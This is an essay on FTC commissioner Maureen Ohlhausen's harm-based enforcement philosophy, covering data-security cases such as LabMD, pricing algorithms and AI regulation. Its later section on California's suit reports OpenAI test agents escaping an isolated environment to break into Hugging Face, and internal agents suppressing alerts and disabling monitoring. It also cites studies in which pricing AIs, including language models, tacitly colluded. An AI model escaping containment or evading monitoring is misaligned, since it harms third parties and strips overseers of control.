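Privacy advocates and scholars object that an injury test misses harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or leave no evidence. Ohlhausen's approach partly addressed this objection. She said the FTC looks at total harm as well as individual harm, so a small injury to a great many people can justify a case, and her standard covered delayed harms if they were likely enough. In her keynote, she had also recognized one of their main worries, that companies can assemble harmless-looking scraps of data into a sensitive "mosaic" of a person. She suggested adding a harm-based approach to the usual system of privacy notices and consent.

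Proving injury is the harder problem. Ohlhausen wanted strong evidence linking a company's conduct to an injury, but a victim of identity theft often cannot tell which of several breached companies lost the data. The FTC's own economists have tended to regard privacy injuries as speculative, which is one reason the agency has rarely sought money for them. Companies may also know far more than the people they deal with, and someone who does not know what a company did with their data will struggle to show that it hurt them. *The Taking Economy*, an essay by a law professor and a technology ethnographer, argues that this imbalance of information and power is a basic problem with firms such as Uber, and that consumer protection law should be updated to address it.

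Courts had not settled how much proof of injury to require. In *Comments in Advance of FTC Public Workshop on Informational Injury*, Lammi and Andrews (2017), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business law firm and policy center, cited three federal appeals courts that had found the risk of future identity theft too speculative to support a lawsuit. They wanted the FTC to follow that approach, which is stricter than Ohlhausen's "likely" standard. On the same day, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told the agency in *Informational Injury in FTC Privacy and Data Security Cases* that courts had let people sue over a heightened risk of identity theft after a breach.

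### Fair notice and reasonable security

Lammi and Andrews also disliked the phrase "informational injury," because it might suggest that merely collecting information hurts someone. Their larger objection concerned fair notice, the principle that the government should tell people what the law requires before punishing them. The FTC had settled dozens of data security cases and treated the settlements as guidance. But a typical complaint listed many failings as unlawful "taken together," so another company could not tell which had mattered. The Mercatus Center called the settlements a "mountain" that businesses had to sift through, and said they lacked the discipline of real common law, which judges build by deciding contested cases.

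The best-known dispute involved the hotel group Wyndham. The FTC sued it in 2012 after hackers broke in and allegedly ran up fraudulent charges on guests' cards. The Third Circuit appeals court upheld the FTC's authority in 2015, but acknowledged that "it may be unfair to expect private parties back in 2008" to have studied FTC complaints and settlements. When the judges asked whether the agency had ever told the public to consult those documents, the FTC's lawyers could offer no examples.

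Ohlhausen had defended the FTC's approach a few months before that ruling, when Jeffrey Eisenach raised the objection with her at the American Enterprise Institute. She said that companies had to take reasonable precautions with sensitive data, and that the FTC had held to that principle under both parties. What was reasonable depended on the size of the company and the sensitivity of the data. She did not want the agency to set one level of security for everyone, because threats change so fast that it "would be out of date before the ink was dry." She answered the complaint that the FTC was punishing victims of crime by comparing such companies to a hotel owner who knows that anyone can open the rooms with a credit card and blames the burglars. She also suggested that the cases so far had been easy, saying "I don't think we've really gotten close to the line," and gave the example of a company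 that had left tapes of medical data in a car all weekend.

This is a good defense of those cases, because a company with no firewall can tell without a rule that its security is inadequate. The defense is weaker for a company that has taken most of the sensible precautions and missed a few, since it can learn little from the FTC's settlements about how much security is enough. Ohlhausen's plan to publish lessons from closed investigations would have helped such a company, because those investigations involved companies whose security the agency had found good enough.

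### LabMD

LabMD, a medical testing laboratory in Georgia, fought the FTC instead of settling, and its case tested both Ohlhausen's view of harm and the reasonableness standard. For 11 months, file-sharing software on LabMD's system had exposed a file containing the records of 9,300 people. According to Lammi and Andrews, the only outsider to obtain the file was Tiversa, a security company that contacted the FTC after LabMD declined to hire it. Michael Chappell, the FTC's chief administrative law judge, dismissed the case. The National Law Review reported that he found no injury because the agency could not identify anyone who had suffered physical or economic harm in the seven years since the exposure.

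The commissioners reversed him in 2016. Their opinion, written by Chairwoman Edith Ramirez, held that disclosing health information without permission "is in and of itself a substantial injury," according to the FTC's announcement. They also found that further harm had been likely, because millions of people using the file-sharing network could have reached the file. The absence of known victims was weaker evidence of no harm than it seemed, because the people affected had not been notified and the FTC had to order LabMD to notify them.

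Ohlhausen joined this 3–0 decision. The U.S. Senate's *FTC Stakeholder Perspectives* lists her, Ramirez and Terrell McSweeny as the three commissioners in office that September. So six months before she told the lawyers in Atlanta that the agency should concentrate on concrete harm, she had voted to treat the exposure of a medical file as sufficient harm in itself. The two positions are compatible if medical records are a special case, and she had long included medical information among the things the FTC protects. But her 2017 list has no obvious place for an exposure with no further consequences. She did not mention LabMD in the Atlanta speech, which she gave while the company's appeal was pending.

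LabMD also argued that it had not received fair notice. According to Dechert's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific in Its Data Security*, the commissioners rejected this argument because the FTC had applied the same basic standard for nearly 15 years.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the FTC's order in June 2018. Judge Gerald Tjoflat, writing for the court in *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), did not decide whether exposure alone is an injury and assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct was unfair. The Washington Legal Foundation (2018) noted that he also required the FTC to ground its unfairness standards in well-established law, and that he found the source in this case to be negligence law. That helps Ohlhausen's defense, since negligence is a test of reasonable care that has applied to businesses for generations.

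The order failed because it told LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program without telling it to stop any specific practice. A court can punish a company for disobeying an order only on clear and convincing evidence, and it cannot apply that test to what Tjoflat called an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Ropes & Gray, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Cybersecurity Order Against LabMD*, 2018).

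The ruling exposed a difficulty in Ohlhausen's case for enforcement over rules. The FTC can judge in hindsight that a laboratory was careless without knowing exactly what good security required. But to write an order that a court will enforce, it must specify what the company has to do or stop doing, often for the next 20 years. The FTC then faces the knowledge problem again, though for one company instead of an industry. A detailed list of safeguards can also go out of date in an order, just as it can in a rule.

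## Pricing algorithms and the governance of AI

Ohlhausen took the same approach to competition law, the other half of Section 5. By 2017, software that sets prices automatically had spread from stock trading to online shops, and some scholars feared that companies would use it to collude without leaving evidence. In a speech that May, *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?*, Ohlhausen (2017) called some of these concerns "a bit alarmist" and argued that existing antitrust law could handle them.

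Ohlhausen began with an example of three gas stations in a desert town in 1970, the only ones within 150 miles. At six every Monday morning, one owner raises his posted price by five cents, and at ten he lowers it again. If the other owners each decide to copy him and the higher price sticks, drivers pay more but nobody has broken the law. The owners would break the law if they agreed on the increase. Ohlhausen explained that the law allows independent copying because "there is no sensible remedy here." A court cannot order a station to ignore its competitors' posted prices without regulating prices itself. Antitrust agencies instead prosecute agreements and try to block mergers that would make such coordination easy.

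She then supposed that the owners had binoculars and could read each other's signs from their offices. An agency might consider in a future merger that binoculars make rivals' prices easier to follow, but nobody would ban them. She thought the same of a company that uses software to watch the market and adjust its own prices. Competitors who program their software to signal to one another, however, are making an illegal agreement by new means, as airlines had done through a shared reservation system in a 1993 case. Concealment was also an old problem, which the Justice Department dealt with by treating conspirators leniently if they confessed early. The department had collected about $11 billion in price-fixing fines since 1997.

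Her last example was an outside company that gathers confidential pricing plans from several competitors and then sets prices for all of them. She told her listeners to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob," because if Bob is not allowed to do this, software probably isn't either.

Terrell McSweeny, a Democratic commissioner, had spoken on the same subject in Oxford the day before. In *Algorithms and Coordinated Effects*, McSweeny (2017) agreed that pricing algorithms should stay legal and that price fixing by software is still price fixing. She was more worried about high prices that nobody had agreed on. In many markets, all the sellers would gain from keeping prices up, but each gains more by undercutting the others, so prices fall. She argued that consumers benefit from this failure to coordinate, and that better software might end it. She cited a model by the economist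 Bruno Salcedo in which companies that could decode each other's algorithms reached near-monopoly prices. Given the option to hide their algorithms, they chose not to. She also described a trial at European gas stations in which pricing software raised margins by 5%, though she warned that the stations might simply have got better at charging some customers more.

The Bob test works for go-betweens but doesn't help with two programs that have access only to each other's public prices, because Bob may lawfully watch his rival's sign all day. Ohlhausen could tolerate coordination through public prices among people partly because, as she said, it often breaks down. Software might make it last. Her point about remedies is also weaker for software, because engineers can test and change a pricing program, whereas a judge cannot order a gas station owner to forget what he has seen.

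### Later evidence on pricing software

When the two commissioners spoke, McSweeny called the concern "still largely theoretical." Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues tested it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) by having simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs were not told to collude and could not communicate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised them again. Economists look for such punishment as a sign of collusion. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, which made the result seem remote from real markets. But in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer got high prices from language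 models within a few hundred rounds.

The best field evidence comes from German gas stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues (2024) had to infer which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in their pricing patterns. In markets with two stations, margins rose only when both had adopted the software. That fits weaker competition better than it fits one station understanding its customers better.

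RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, is much closer to Bob. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential lease data and received recommended rents in return. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, the company would stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents and would train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. So Ohlhausen was probably right that existing law could reach such a vendor, although a settlement does not prove it. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had all used one company's pricing software, but that software did not pass confidential data between them.

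Some states have passed laws of their own. Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from using software that coordinates rents among them. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others into adopting its prices. It also makes it easier for lawsuits over such conduct to survive an early motion to dismiss. Both laws deal with shared tools, so two stations whose separate programs each learn to keep prices high are still largely in the same legal position as the man with the ladder.

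### Applying her approach to AI

Ohlhausen left the FTC before today's AI systems existed, and she is not known for any detailed statement on how to govern them. The arguments below come from other people. Some of them reason much as she did, but their arguments are not evidence of her views.

People disagree about whether existing law is enough, but hardly anyone disputes the basic claim behind the Bob test, that this law still applies when a company uses AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden and favored far more aggressive enforcement than Ohlhausen, made that case in an interview with Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026), *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's current Republican chair, has warned that the people responsible for "rogue" AI, not the tools, will answer for it, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues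 a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026).

*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* makes the fullest recent argument for relying on existing law, at least for now. The International Center for Law & Economics, which applies economics to law, wrote it for the White House science office. The Center recommends "strategic forbearance," which means enforcing general laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while collecting evidence about what AI does. Its main reason is option value. A government that waits can still write a rule later, when it knows more, whereas acting early brings costs it may not be able to recover. The Center adds that early rules tend to ban useful things and miss the real harms. As an example of rules that outlived their assumptions, it cites a federal standard requiring foot-operated car brakes, which makes little sense for a driverless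 car. General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car in 2018, waited 15 months before regulators sought public comment, and gave up in 2020.

The Center's model for forbearance is a 2004 law on commercial space travel. Congress barred federal safety rules for the people on board unless a serious incident occurred, and companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. The Center credits this policy with helping the industry grow. But the government kept its power to license launches and to protect people on the ground, who had not consented to the risks. For AI that could harm outsiders, the precedent is therefore closer to an argument for licensing than for forbearance. Congress has also repeatedly extended the waiting period, which was first set to end in 2012 and now runs to 2028, so waiting for better evidence does not guarantee that anyone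 will act on it.

In 2024 the FTC complained that Rytr, a small company with an AI writing assistant, offered a tool that could produce detailed product reviews with little input from the user, and it barred the company from offering such a service. Ferguson dissented, objecting that the agency was condemning a tool because some customers might use it to lie. Under his leadership the FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025, partly because it unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Krawiec's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. A month later the agency's consumer protection director said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

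The Rytr case shows one advantage of acting case by case, because a mistake that binds one company is fairly easy to undo. Undoing this one took a year, but little had changed in that time except the commission's majority and the president's policy. Ohlhausen had defended the FTC's data security work by arguing that it applied the same principle under both parties, and companies that build AI tools cannot count on the same consistency.

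### The case for acting in advance

Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC when it put broadband under Title II in 2015, so he opposed Ohlhausen in her main dispute. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he concedes part of her argument, writing that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today." He would therefore regulate how powerful companies behave rather than specify the technology. These companies would first have to offer computing power and AI models to others on fair terms, and an expert agency would then deal with safety, discrimination and fraud. Wheeler thinks the order matters because officials cannot hold anyone accountable for a system they cannot see or test.

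Wheeler's example from the Telecommunications Act of 1996 does little to support his argument. The Act required the FCC to open up markets that a few companies controlled. The FCC responded with more than 100 rulemakings and other actions, but Wheeler himself concludes 30 years later that "scale won." Deciding what counts as a fair price for access also requires the kind of industry knowledge Ohlhausen said agencies lack.

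Wheeler touches there on a better argument, about incentives, which Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) develops. The argument is that the big internet companies kept the profits from their decisions and left the public to bear the risks, and that many of the same companies are now doing this with AI. Pointing to the knowledge problem doesn't answer this, because a company can know exactly what danger it is creating and still have little reason to reduce it.

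Other proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems at any given time. Beier and MacCarthy (2026, *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*) want mandatory independent audits. OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements tied to what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). California already requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Regulators need less foresight to write rules like these than the FCC needed for its FireWire requirement, because the developer studies its own model and officials check the work. Someone still has to decide which results are bad enough to stop a release.

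### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law on frontier developers, which had been in force for about six months, did not prevent this. In August, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI that it posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States," in a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16.

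Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety. The second is that OpenAI became a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which put the public and critical infrastructure at risk. Public nuisance is an old legal category for conduct, such as polluting a river, that interferes with rights everyone shares. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

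The suit is close to what Ohlhausen recommended, though it uses state law. It concerns one company and an actual event, and it relies on general law, so Bonta did not need a new statute on AI agents. It could achieve a good deal, since he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He also alleges that the company has not been open about its violations and that nobody outside it knows their full extent. A lawsuit can force it to hand over documents. Other labs will study the outcome.

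However, California will have to say which safeguards were necessary if it wants an order that works. The LabMD ruling does not bind a state court, but the same difficulty arises, and security for AI agents is much less settled than security for a medical laboratory. The deception claim, like those against D-Link, could not be brought against a company that had made no promises. If OpenAI is right that its competitors have the same problem, an order against OpenAI alone leaves most of it in place.

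The suit came too late to help Hugging Face or to prevent much of what followed. In early October, six weeks before California sued, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A contested case can take years, while developers replace their models every few months. *Too little, too late* (Baer and Wheeler, 2026) makes a similar complaint about antitrust enforcement in technology markets. The delay is probably tolerable in this case, since Hugging Face survived and other companies could learn from the attack, but it would not be if the first serious incident caused damage that nobody could repair.

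### Shavell's conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell worked out when lawsuits control risk less well than rules do. He compared the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for all of the harm, whether that party might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

The first of these usually favors liability because, as Ohlhausen argued, companies tend to know more than officials do. AI labs do too, but by a smaller margin than usual, because they do not fully understand their own models. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in unprecedented. Administrative costs also tend to favor liability, since courts act only after someone is harmed. But regulation would be fairly cheap to run, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to supervise.

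Ability to pay is a much bigger problem. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that costs $1 billion would halve the risk, saving society $5 billion in expected harm. But the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it is worth, so its expected liability is only $100 million, and the precaution would reduce that by $50 million. A company that cares only about money would not spend $1 billion to save $50 million, however well it understood the danger.

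If victims had only an even chance of tracing the harm and winning in court, the saving would fall to $25 million. This is Shavell's third point, and it matters for AI because harm to third parties and hard-to-prove injuries are both likely to be common.

A company worth $200 billion would break even on the same precaution, and the largest AI developers are worth more than that. Liability should therefore influence them more than it influences a start-up, at least for harms they could pay for. No company could pay for a harm of many trillions of dollars, or one that killed a large number of people. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller companies, if insurers could price the risk.

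Shavell was writing mainly about payment after harm, while Ohlhausen's standard also covered "likely" harm. But a 1% chance is not likely in the ordinary sense. In the LabMD decision, which Ohlhausen joined, the commissioners said a practice could be unfair even if the probability of injury was low, as long as the injury would be large. That reading would cover the company in the example. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that reading in 2016 when it put the FTC's order on hold, writing that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. On the court's reading, the FTC could not use the unfairness test against a 1% risk of catastrophe, even with perfect evidence of the risk.

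Shavell himself concluded that society should generally use liability and regulation together. A rule can set minimum precautions against harm that a company could never pay for, and liability gives the company a reason to go beyond that minimum where it knows more than the regulator.

### The costs of acting too early

Irreversible harm also weakens the option value argument. Economists developed much of that idea to think about the environment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that uncertainty is a reason to hold back from an irreversible project, such as damming a valley. By that reasoning, uncertainty about AI favors waiting to regulate only if regulation is harder to reverse than the harm it would prevent.

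People who share Ohlhausen's outlook reply that regulation is often hard to reverse. The International Center for Law & Economics cites Adam Thierer's work on telecommunications rules that delayed digital networks and mobile phones and kept shaping the industry after the rules were obsolete. Ohlhausen had borrowed the phrase "permissionless innovation" from Thierer. When a rule delays a medicine by ten years, the resulting deaths are irreversible too. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, take the possibility of irreversible harm from AI seriously but warn that overly strict rules could push development into countries with less oversight.

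Rules can also protect the companies they are meant to restrain, because a large company can absorb the cost of lawyers and audits more easily than a new competitor. Many in Washington suspect this. In September 2026 Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that were asking for safety regulation while also seeking an antitrust exemption to agree on limits to AI development (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The next month the Trump administration called the exemption request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Ohlhausen's gas station speech helps explain why the companies want an exemption. She defined a cartel as an agreement among competitors to fix prices or output, and a joint slowdown could look a lot like an agreement to fix output.

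Exempting small companies can reduce the risk that regulation entrenches large ones. California applies the heaviest duties in its frontier AI law only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But the exemption also covers the small, poorly funded developers that liability deters least.

The federal government's recent approach to frontier models has drawn objections from people who would normally oppose new rules. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a testing program that it described as voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the program had become a licensing system in practice, after the administration withdrew public access to one Anthropic model and had OpenAI limit another model to a small group of American companies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody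 knew what had made the withheld models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Officials were deciding case by case, as Ohlhausen preferred, but they were acting before any harm had occurred and without the published legal test that she thought made such decisions fair. Under a written rule, the companies would at least have known what they had to fix.
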